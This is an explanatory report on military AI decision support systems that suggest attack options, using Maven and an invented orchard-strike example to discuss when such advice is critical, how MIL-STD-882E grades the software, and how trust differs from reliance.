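# Critical decision support in military tactics: systems that suggest attack options and the trust they require

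## How a system that suggests attack options works

A decision support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations and formally leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for tasks ranging from moving spare parts to spotting aircraft on radar. Some systems also suggest what a commander should consider attacking, with which weapon and how. A person still picks an option and gives the order, which may be why these systems long drew little notice. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the international debate about military AI has mostly concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. But advice about whom to attack can be wrong, and the person who receives it often has little time to check it. To judge how far to trust it, a commander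 needs some understanding of what the software does.

Military planners sort decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, a government decides what it wants from a war and what it will spend on it. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns that link battles and movements across a region. The tactical level covers a single fight, such as a battalion at a river crossing, where decisions are due in minutes or hours. Nadibaidze and colleagues place real-time weapon choice at the tactical level but detecting and prioritizing targets at the operational level, so one system may well serve both. Most of the uses publicly known by September 2024, when they wrote their review, were at those two levels.

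A course of action is a possible plan that states which forces do what, when and by which route, such as "Take the north road round the village and hold the bridge by noon." An attack option is a narrower kind of course of action that specifies a target, a weapon, something to carry the weapon and a time. Much military software proposes neither, and only describes the situation, such as by mapping last night's sightings, or predicts what will happen, such as where a convoy will be by morning. Software that recommends how to hit the convoy does what Nadibaidze and colleagues call prescription.

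### One target, step by step

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. The assessment of one strike then informs the search for the next target. Most of the work comes early in the cycle. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, which helps to explain why the software has spread first in the early steps.

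In an invented example, a brigade has lost supply trucks to rocket fire two nights running, and its headquarters wants to find the launcher. By dawn it has three reports. A radar satellite recorded a large metal object in an orchard at 06:10, a listening post took a bearing on a short radio transmission at 06:25, and a drone filmed the same orchard at 06:40. None of these proves much alone. Fusion software plots them on one map, aligns their times, and computes how likely they are to come from a single object, given each sensor's error and the distance a truck could have driven in half an hour. The intelligence officer sees one symbol in the orchard and can click on it to see the separate reports. The symbol would look the same if the software had mistakenly merged two vehicles into one.

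A vision model then goes through the drone video and outputs a box, a label and a score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.81". In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software of this kind, the box is yellow and an analyst confirms or rejects the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A score of 0.81 means an 81% chance of being right only if engineers have checked that about 81 in 100 detections with that score were correct on similar images.

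The software ranks the launcher against the other candidates found that morning. In a deliberately simple version, it multiplies each candidate's score by a value that staff officers have already set for that kind of target, say 9 for a launcher and 10 for a command post. The launcher gets 9 × 0.81 = 7.3, which places it above a suspected command post with a score of 0.55, which gets 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. A real system would have to weigh more factors, such as how soon the target may leave, but the officer sees much the same list, with the launcher at the top. The ranking depends on values the staff set perhaps weeks ago and is affected by any error the vision model made that morning.

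An analyst selects a target, such as a launcher, and asks the software how to hit it. The software eliminates every platform that is out of range or carries the wrong munition, then sorts the rest. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, users compare the remaining options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The tool that proposes platforms and munitions is called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

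Each pairing also needs an estimate of civilian harm. The software takes a map of buildings, an assumption about how many people are inside them at that hour, and the area the munition would damage, then counts the people assumed to be inside that area. If the database lists four residents in a farmhouse beside the orchard, but two displaced families moved in last week, the estimate will be wrong and nothing on the display will indicate the error.

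The officer now sees something like this:

| Attack option (invented) | Time to strike | Main drawback | Civilians at risk (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone overhead, small missile | 3 minutes | One missile left | 0–1 |
| Artillery, guided shell | 6 minutes | Reveals the battery's position | 0–2 |
| Aircraft, large bomb | 25 minutes | Launcher may have gone | 2–4 |

The table of options has no row for "keep watching and do nothing yet", which is also a course of action. The officer can still choose it, but has to think of it unprompted.

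*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the risks of such software, describes a case in which conditions change while people deliberate. The target prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

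The software has little left to compute when the commander decides. The commander reviews the option, the image and the estimate, then approves the option, rejects it or asks for more. The software can record the answer and pass on the order. Afterwards, a sensor scans the orchard again, a person judges whether the launcher was destroyed, and the result is used in the next round.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

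Three quite different techniques produced that table, and they differ in what they take in and in what comes out.

The oldest methods are rules and search. A rule-based system applies rules that a programmer wrote to structured facts such as positions, fuel and ranges, and the same input always yields the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Search, or optimisation, applies the same idea to many combinations. Ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many for a staff to check by hand. A program can find the assignment with the shortest total time or the lowest estimated harm, depending on what the staff asked for. It solves the problem only as someone wrote it, so it ignores any consideration that nobody entered.

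An image classifier takes in pixels and produces a label, usually with a box around the object and a confidence score. Engineers train it by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, rather than by writing rules for what a launcher looks like. Maven's training used millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware. The resulting model is fast and can cover far more video than any team of analysts. However, it can only identify a truck, not propose what to do about it. An officer also cannot inspect the model to find the reason for a label, as one could with a range formula.

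Large language models, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, a program picks one, and the process repeats. A language model can summarise forty intercepted messages, answer a typed question or draft a course of action in good staff prose. It can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS recounts his statement from a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The text reads equally well whether a distance in it is right or wrong, so a careful designer has the model fetch the distance from the range formula and copy it.

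A single attack option can pass through several components. A classifier labels a launcher, an optimiser pairs it with a drone, and a language model may write the two-sentence justification beneath the option. The officer sees the option as one line in a table. Whether that line deserves trust depends on each component, and an error in the label affects every later step.

### Earlier machines for making plans

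Suggesting attack options is a narrow task. Generating a whole course of action, with many units moving against an enemy who reacts, is much harder. Researchers were working on that problem long before language models existed.

CADET, short for Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, came out of US Army research around 2000. An officer entered the outline of a brigade's plan, such as which battalion would attack and where, and which would guard the flank. The software broke each task into smaller ones, assigned them to units, chose routes, estimated losses and fuel use, and added the enemy's likely reaction and a response to it. It produced a timetable with a row for each unit, which a staff would otherwise spend hours filling in. Its developers, Alexander Kott and colleagues, reported in 2002 that its plans compared favourably with those of human planners. All of its tactical knowledge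 came from rules that people had written, which made it predictable but limited it to the sort of battle they had in mind.

In the late 2000s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Deep Green, a name that echoed the chess computer Deep Blue. It was meant to let a commander sketch a plan on a screen, which one component would turn into something a simulator could run. The simulator would play the plan many times against possible enemy plans and store the branching futures. Another component would compare reports from the battle with those futures and flag the ones that were becoming more likely, so that the staff could prepare for them early. Unlike a chess program, which has the whole board in view and rules that never change, a headquarters works from reports that arrive late and are sometimes false.

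With language models, users no longer have to enter a plan in a form the machine can parse. CSIS describes a demonstration published in 2023 by Palantir, the company behind Maven's software. In it, an analyst types a question about the battlefield, gets back information and several proposed courses of action, and starts parts of the chosen one from the same window. The scenario was hypothetical, but the US Air Force has since run trials that compared option-writing software with its own staff. CADET and Deep Green separately calculated whether the trucks had enough fuel and how the fight might go. A language model alone lacks this separate calculation, though a designer can connect a tool that provides it. Otherwise, the model produces a plausible description of a plan, and someone else has to do the calculations.

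### Software without much AI: the Ukrainian systems

Software can matter a great deal to an attack without containing a learned model. Ukraine's Kropyva, which a volunteer group built in 2014, runs on an Android tablet. A scout enters a target's coordinates, and the application sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the ballistic calculation. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta similarly shares enemy positions in real time, and the press has likened both systems to Uber. Delta, which Ukraine's defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders live maps for managing a battle and planning attacks. These descriptions date from September 2024, when it was uncertain whether Kropyva and GIS Arta contained AI at all, and some experts called them traditional software.

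### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS uses "Maven" for the programme, which includes the target-recognition models, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform on which people see the models' output and act on it. News reports often treat the two as one.

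CSIS reports that Palantir's documentation lists the system's functions as managing the battlespace, managing targets, planning and carrying out operations, showing vision detections, clearing intelligence for release to allies, and generative AI. An operator can go from a detection to a strike order, and then watch the result, without changing programs. According to Tom's Hardware, the system outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that users can also ask the system questions in ordinary language. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the platform was built for the people who run operations, and that its founding chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, fought largely to get AI to them without going through the intelligence staff.

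Much of the gain in speed probably comes from bringing data together in one system rather than from clever models. Cukor has said that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from detection to strike used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief on the "six, eight, ten" systems that Maven had replaced.

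US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its version of the Maven Smart System from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The number of users has grown faster. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the system had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon is extending it to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau, so most of those users are unlikely to be choosing targets.

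Figures for how many targets the system handles need more care because they count different things. Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day; CSIS gives more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours. Both are official or widely reported counts of strikes. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. That is a claim about capacity, and CSIS traces the fivefold gain to one anonymous official in Manson's book. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave the highest figure, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, at a Palantir conference. At that rate, the system would produce about three times as many recommendations in an hour as US forces struck targets on an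 average day of the war. None of these figures comes with a count of how many targets were correctly identified.

The best-known evidence of efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The assessment that CSIS quotes calls the performance equal, but it too gives no error rate, and exercises put less strain on software than combat does.

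The language models inside Maven are harder to identify. Palantir brought Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks from late 2024, and for some time it was the only language model there. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described it to Scientific American as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and he mentioned Maven users working with ChatGPT and with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic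 by October*).

Other accounts are hard to reconcile with his. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report from early October carried by MyJoyOnline, quotes people familiar with the matter who said that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The department then announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, which MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* also reports. His account and the BBC's could both be true if the department kept using Claude elsewhere after removing it from Maven. Kahn, though, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly.

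Two language models can draft different options from the same reports, and Michael said that the models suit different missions. An officer who had spent the spring learning where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong would have had to start again when another model replaced it, even though the window and the yellow boxes on the map stayed the same.

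## What makes military decision support critical

A misleading summary does little damage when an officer uses it to prepare next week's briefing, because somebody will probably notice the mistake before it matters. The same mistake in a summary about the launcher in the orchard could kill the people in the farmhouse within six minutes. Military decision support includes both kinds of use and many in between. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published with its own observations, covers software that advises on whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what an adversary will do next.

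Here, decision support is critical if acting on its wrong advice can kill people or cause irreversible loss before anyone can fully check that advice. Acting on advice can also mean doing nothing, as when a nurse leaves a patient alone because the software has not sounded an alarm.

### Severe harm and too little time

Decision support is critical only when an error could cause severe, irreversible harm and there is too little time to check the system's suggestion fully. This excludes software for designing bridges, where an error could kill hundreds but engineers have months to find it. It also excludes a rushed order for rations, because a mistake there would not cause harm of that kind.

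Death is the clearest case of severe and irreversible harm. "Irreversible loss" here means a loss about as grave as a death or a permanent injury, such as the destruction of a besieged town's only water plant. Without that threshold, even burnt fuel would count. An expensive drone doesn't qualify if the air force can buy another. Detention is a borderline case. A prisoner can't get back a month spent in a cell, but the harm builds up day by day, so a reviewer who discovers a wrongful detention on the second day can prevent most of it.

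A full check compares the advice with evidence that did not come through the same software, thoroughly enough that a serious error would probably show up. Advice meets the time condition when a full check would take longer than the time left to act. Two hours of watching the farmhouse might reveal the displaced families, but the launcher could be gone in 25 minutes. If no other evidence exists, the advice is critical however long the staff can wait.

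The launcher's crew sets the deadline in that example, but a headquarters often sets its own. The ICRC points out that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. A commander who is able to wait can therefore sometimes turn a critical recommendation into an ordinary one. Holland Michel cites estimates that faster software could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Less of the advice is critical if staff use the saved time for checking, but more of it is if they use that time for more targets.

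### What raises the stakes

Many of the people whom wrong advice could kill never accepted the risk. The family in the farmhouse has no say in whether the brigade uses the software and cannot challenge its recommendations. This makes an error harder to justify and may make it harder to find, since the people who know most about the farmhouse are outside the headquarters. The ICRC gives the example of people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers, whom a biased system could expose to greater danger. A system can also be critical when the people at risk have consented, as with a route planner that sends a platoon of volunteers into a minefield.

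An opponent who tries to deceive the system also makes relying on it riskier. Decoys and false radio traffic can make it wrong when commanders most need it, so a good record last month is weaker evidence that it will be right tonight. But an error in software that routes ships around storms can drown a crew with no enemy involved, so deception isn't necessary for a system to be critical either.

The last aggravating condition is late or missing feedback. A targeting staff may see a burnt-out vehicle on the drone video and never learn whether it was the launcher or a farm truck. If the officer rejects an option, nobody finds out what the strike would have done. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) cites research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated. Even a known outcome may reveal little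 about the plan's quality, because luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed.

A lack of immediate feedback matters for the next strike, because a staff that never learns of an error is likely to repeat it. Commanders also find it harder to learn from experience when the software deserves trust. The definition of critical decision support does not include this lack of feedback, because immediate feedback would not bring back anyone killed by the first mistake.

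### Five hard cases

Probasco and colleagues list both resupply and predictive maintenance among the proposed military uses of AI, and either can become critical when mistakes can't be corrected in time. Ordinarily, if a spare-parts planner orders too few fuel pumps, some trucks stand idle for a week and a clerk corrects the forecast. But suppose that a garrison is cut off and only one more aircraft can land before the weather closes in. The planner makes the same calculation as on any other day and fills the last pallet with tyres, because its data wrongly record that the field hospital has enough blood. The hospital then runs short, and nobody can send more.

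A hospital sepsis alert monitors patients' records for signs that an infection is turning into sepsis, a reaction in which the body damages its own organs. A doctor can check a false alarm fairly easily by examining the patient and ordering blood tests. A missed case is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look. The miss does little harm if the ward still examines every patient on a fixed schedule, but the software is critical if the hospital has cut those rounds because it has the alert. No enemy is trying to fool the software, and staff usually learn within days how the patient fared, although treatment can hide whether the alarm was right.

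The weapon-matching tool in the orchard example is critical when a commander has minutes to choose. But planners may also use it to prepare for a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, that they don't expect to strike for a month. They then have time to work through the weapons tables by hand and get a second estimate of who lives nearby. The tool saves them labour, and they will probably catch any error in it before the strike. If the strike suddenly becomes urgent and the staff have only the tool's output, the same recommendation becomes critical.

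A display of protected sites marks hospitals, schools and other places on a map so that planners can avoid them. Suppose a clinic has moved into a former warehouse and the database still lists the warehouse. An officer checking the map just before a strike sees no marking on the building and may take that as permission to strike. The display is therefore critical in that use, even though it recommends nothing. An aid worker using the same map to plan next year's repairs can visit the building to check. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), by two Pentagon engineers, includes managing no-strike lists among the engineering tasks that affect civilian harm, along with weapon selection and AI tools for targeting.

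An evacuation router, which picks roads for getting people out of danger, can be critical even though its purpose is to save lives. A bad route delays people by an hour in a flood drill, but under shelling it may lead buses onto a mined road, and the passengers usually can't check the route or choose another bus. If the enemy learns which road the software tends to pick, they may even mine that road.

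Whether decision support software is critical depends on how it is used. A buyer can't settle this for good when signing the contract, because a later change in staffing or deadlines can make an ordinary aid critical without any change to the code.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

Critical decision support can be as deadly as an autonomous weapon, but a person has to act on its advice. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska drew this distinction at a 2023 conference panel, as *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports. She said that a decision-making system can connect its data processing to the use of force, for instance because the software is part of a weapon, while decision support lacks that connection. Probasco and colleagues similarly exclude software that steers a missile in its final approach or controls a swarm of drones.

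Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in that nothing is fired unless a person acts. If an officer ignores a table of attack options for a drone, the drone launches no missile. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it is an autonomous weapon, even though a person can intervene.

The test and Klonowska's definition give different classifications for the software of a drone that finds a target, waits for a person's approval and then attacks by itself. Under the test, the software is decision support while the drone waits, because it does nothing without the approval. Under Klonowska's definition, it is a decision-making system from the start, because it is already connected to force, whether or not a human has a role. Her stricter definition has a practical advantage, because once that connection exists, removing the approval step may take only a small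 change to the software.

A single strike can involve both kinds of system. Decision support may propose attacking the launcher with a missile, an officer approves, and software in the missile steers it to the target. If the supposed launcher is a farm truck, perfect guidance makes the result worse because the missile hits the truck.

### Does human approval make advice the lesser risk?

One side of this dispute holds that advice is safer than autonomy because a person can refuse it. An officer may know that displaced families have moved into the farmhouse, even if the database doesn't list them. The software may also help the officer protect them. The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions against civilian harm and to assess the information available to them, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support could help with this. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company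 Thales added at the panel that people have biases too. The software should therefore be compared with the same staff working without it, who may be tired and short of time.

The other side holds that the software has already shaped the decision by the time the officer sees it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the orchard example, the software has merged three sightings into one symbol, ranked the launcher first and left "keep watching" out of the table. The officer can refuse a bad option but not a choice someone else made earlier that the screen doesn't show. Holland Michel argues that when one system combines many steps that people used to take separately, the user may be left to decide only whether to rely on it at all. Klonowska goes further and doubts that anyone can still separate the machine's influence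 from the human's judgement.

The software's influence on a decision depends partly on what it produces. Pavlin distinguished between software that helps people understand a situation and software that suggests actions. The output of a system that detects objects in satellite images usually passes through several people who may catch a mistake. He said there is much less of this "human buffer" when a system selects an action. By that reasoning, a recommended strike deserves more caution than a labelled satellite image. The display of protected sites is an exception, because a planner may treat it as the final check.

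Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies human-machine teams at the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggested that a system could show the advantages and drawbacks of several actions instead of presenting only the one with the highest score. This gives the officer more to question, but only among the actions the system lists.

The disagreement depends on how many errors the approving officer would catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An autonomous weapon that acted on all of them would carry out 10 wrong strikes. An officer with enough time and a second source might catch eight of the errors and approve two. A hurried officer who sees only the system's display might catch one and approve nine. If the faster process also lets the headquarters handle 500 recommendations, the hurried officer would approve 45 wrong strikes at the same error rates,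 more than the 10 the autonomous weapon would carry out from 100 recommendations.

Human approval makes advice the lesser risk only if the person can find errors and doesn't receive more recommendations than they can check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't establish how often approval fails in the field, because the technical failures they list come from experiments with AI models. But they make a good case against assuming that approval solves the problem. They note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover this kind of decision support, so the assumption affects what officials review.

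### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

Safety engineers were grading software by its influence on events long before the current dispute. Military programmes use the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, to identify hazards and reduce risk when their contracts require it. The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, damage or loss. The usual example would be a missile that catches fire in storage. A strike on the wrong building is harder to classify, because the crew meant to hit the building but not to kill a family.

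The text changed slightly on 27 September 2023, when Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian harm requirements among its examples of what programmes should identify. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, none of which concerns the software categories. The policy behind the update gave examples of features such as aborting a weapon after launch and adjusting the size of its explosion. These features limit what a weapon does after someone has chosen the target, but they don't improve that choice.

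The engineers DeLuca and Vega reported in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and they described a possible successor, 882F. Change 1 still appears to be current. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active, and the Air Force cited it in May 2026 in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for one of its test complexes.

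Engineers rate most hazards by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. For software, they combine severity with the degree of control the software has, because past data rarely show how likely a particular function is to fail. The worst severity grade, "Catastrophic", includes any mishap that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The next grade down, "Critical", covers harm such as permanent partial disability, so the word has a milder meaning in the standard than in this report's working definition.

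Engineers then assign the software to one of five control categories, and the two grades together determine how much analysis and testing it needs:

| Control category | What the software does | Minimum work if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
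| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that calls for an immediate set response | Same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions; several independent safeguards exist | Same, but without analysing the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
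| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

A tool that recommends strikes fits category 3 much better than category 4, even if it only informs an operator. Category 3 explicitly includes software that generates "safety-critical" information for critical decisions, and information whose failure could kill is safety-critical. Category 4 is narrower than its name, "Influential", suggests. It covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for mishaps of the two mildest grades. Oddly, the standard also sets a level of work for category 4 software whose failure could kill, and an engineer could use that entry to justify the lower category.

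The choice affects who must agree to the software's risk as well as how much testing it gets. A programme that leaves required work undone may still be able to field the software, but it must record the risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. For potentially fatal software in category 3, the recorded risk is "Serious", and a user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts it. In category 4 the risk is only "Medium", and the user representative's concurrence is not required. Classifying a targeting tool as merely influential could therefore deny the people who will depend on it a formal say in whether its risk is accepted.

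Category 3 assumes several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, which is a weakness when the operator has no independent source. In the orchard example, the officer can open the satellite, radio and drone reports separately, and these may reveal that the software merged two vehicles. But the estimate of civilian harm comes from a single building database. If the estimate is wrong, recalculating it would give the same wrong answer, and a second officer looking at the same screen would add little. The display may therefore meet category 3's assumption for identifying vehicles but not for estimating civilian harm.

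No other category fits exactly. Category 2 includes displays that require an operator to take an immediate, predetermined action to prevent a mishap, such as a warning to shut down an engine. A wrong attack option is different because acting on it causes the harm. Category 2 is still the safer choice when there is no independent source, because in both cases a software error can lead to a death with nothing to stop it. The Department of Defense standard allows a programme to use different categories with formal approval, so a programme could write a version for targeting advice.

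Moving the tool up to category 2 would add an analysis of its code. That could expose a faulty range formula, but it would probably reveal little about why an image classifier mistook a truck for a launcher, and nothing about who moved into the farmhouse last week. A second source of information would address the problem more directly, and the ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check their output against other information. Ordering officers to check each recommendation carefully would be less effective, because the standard ranks procedures and training among the weakest protections and advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could kill.

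## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An officer who has no second source of information to check a recommendation against must either depend on it or refuse it. People in defence call the willingness to depend on it trust, but they often use the same word for following the system (reliance) or for the qualities that make the system good (trustworthiness). These are different, since a staff may rely on a tool it distrusts or trust a tool that is broken.

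### The definitions

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research on why people trust a boss or a colleague. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, which is different from taking one. An officer who would act on a decision support system's next warning already trusts the system, even if no warning comes.

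*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, extends the idea of trust to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow. An officer who believes that the vision model labelled nine of the last ten vehicles correctly may come to trust it and intend to act on its next detection, but then not act because four other alerts arrive in the same minute.

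Here, trust means a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would have serious consequences. This definition follows Mayer and colleagues in treating trust as a willingness, and Lee and See in accepting that people can trust machines. Willingness can change with the stakes even when a person's attitude toward the system does not. An officer whose opinion of a tool stays the same may let it pick a drone's patrol route but not a weapon for use beside a farmhouse.

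Reliance is the observable act of following a system's output, whatever the person's attitude to it. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compliance, which is adopting a system's recommendation, from reliance, which is leaving matters to the system when nothing seems to need human input. For example, firing at a vehicle because the software labelled it a launcher is compliance, while firing near a warehouse because the map of protected sites shows nothing there is reliance in this narrower sense. Both count as reliance here, but the second kind is easier to overlook because it leaves no recommendation in the log.

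A system is trustworthy if its properties, and those of the people who build and run it, justify trust in it. For people, Mayer and colleagues name ability, integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (wishing that person well). Lee and See match these with a machine's performance (what it has done so far), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). A range calculator with a perfect record and a formula that any gunner can follow may still be untrustworthy for rockets if its designers built it for guns.

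Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why people trust, so their three factors describe how the trusted party is perceived. A skilled deceiver could be rated highly on all three. Trustworthiness as defined here doesn't depend on perception. This is closer to the approach of Lee and See, who compare a person's trust with the machine's actual capabilities and call trust calibrated when the two match.

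### Three officers

Three invented officers at the brigade that is hunting the rocket launcher show how the notions separate.

Captain Ruiz distrusts the weapon-matching tool, which has twice proposed a gun that was in the repair shop. Her orders are to forward its top option unless she files a written objection, which she seldom has time to write. According to the log, she followed all 40 recommendations. Measuring her trust by that count would wrongly suggest that she trusts the tool completely. Mayer and colleagues warned against this inference because control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate with someone they don't trust.

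Ruiz's case also shows why a definition of trust from office life is hard to apply to the use of force. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. Ruiz risks a reprimand if she objects too often, and perhaps an inquiry if a strike goes wrong, but the family in the farmhouse stands to lose far more and has not agreed to depend on the tool. The risks that matter to trust therefore have to include those to other people. Otherwise an officer who didn't care about the family would have little reason to ask whether the tool deserved trust.

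Real officers may resemble Ruiz. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, proposed that the public may likewise be more willing to use AI than to trust it. This gap is a paradox only if people need to trust something to use it. Ruiz uses the system because she has orders to, and a civilian may use one because an employer has bought it.

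Major Okafor trusts the fusion software and would act on its symbol in the orchard if she had to. But she has 20 minutes, so she compares the satellite, radio and drone reports herself. She can check the software and still trust it, although people often treat control as the opposite of trust. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and a check takes two minutes, she spends a little over three hours checking for each error she could catch. That is sensible even with a very good tool, because the error might lead to a wrong strike.

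Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) which suggests that people can be both trusting and vigilant. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation, which measures a general tendency to trust it, detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research. A headquarters that chose its most suspicious officers to supervise the software might therefore not get the officers who best detect its failures.

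Lieutenant Lind trusts the software that estimates civilian harm because its figures for 30 strikes in open country matched what he later saw on the drone video. Then the brigade moves to a town full of displaced families, where the building database is two years old. Lind goes on trusting the estimates and acting on them, just as he would if the database were current. Neither an interview with him nor a log of his decisions would reveal the problem, so somebody has to test the software with the data it will use and in the place where he will use it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned.

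### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

Some philosophers would say that Okafor and Lind don't trust their software at all. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, but that one can rely on a person's habits without considering their goodwill. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, whereas someone who breaks a trust can betray the person who trusted them.

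A targeting tool has no goodwill towards the brigade that uses it, so when it labels a farm truck a launcher, it has malfunctioned rather than betrayed anyone. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) set out the objection that "trust" is the wrong word for a person's relationship with present systems, because these have neither intentions nor moral agency. They also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI system because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

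Mayer and colleagues support the objectors more than their frequent citation in work on machines would suggest. Immediately after defining trust, they limit the definition to cases where the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition. Lee and See quote the definition but not the limit. An officer could perhaps perceive volition in a chatbot, but talking politely to it is poor evidence of that. Cohen and colleagues report that people may say "please" to a machine or call it "she", and afterwards describe it as an inanimate object.

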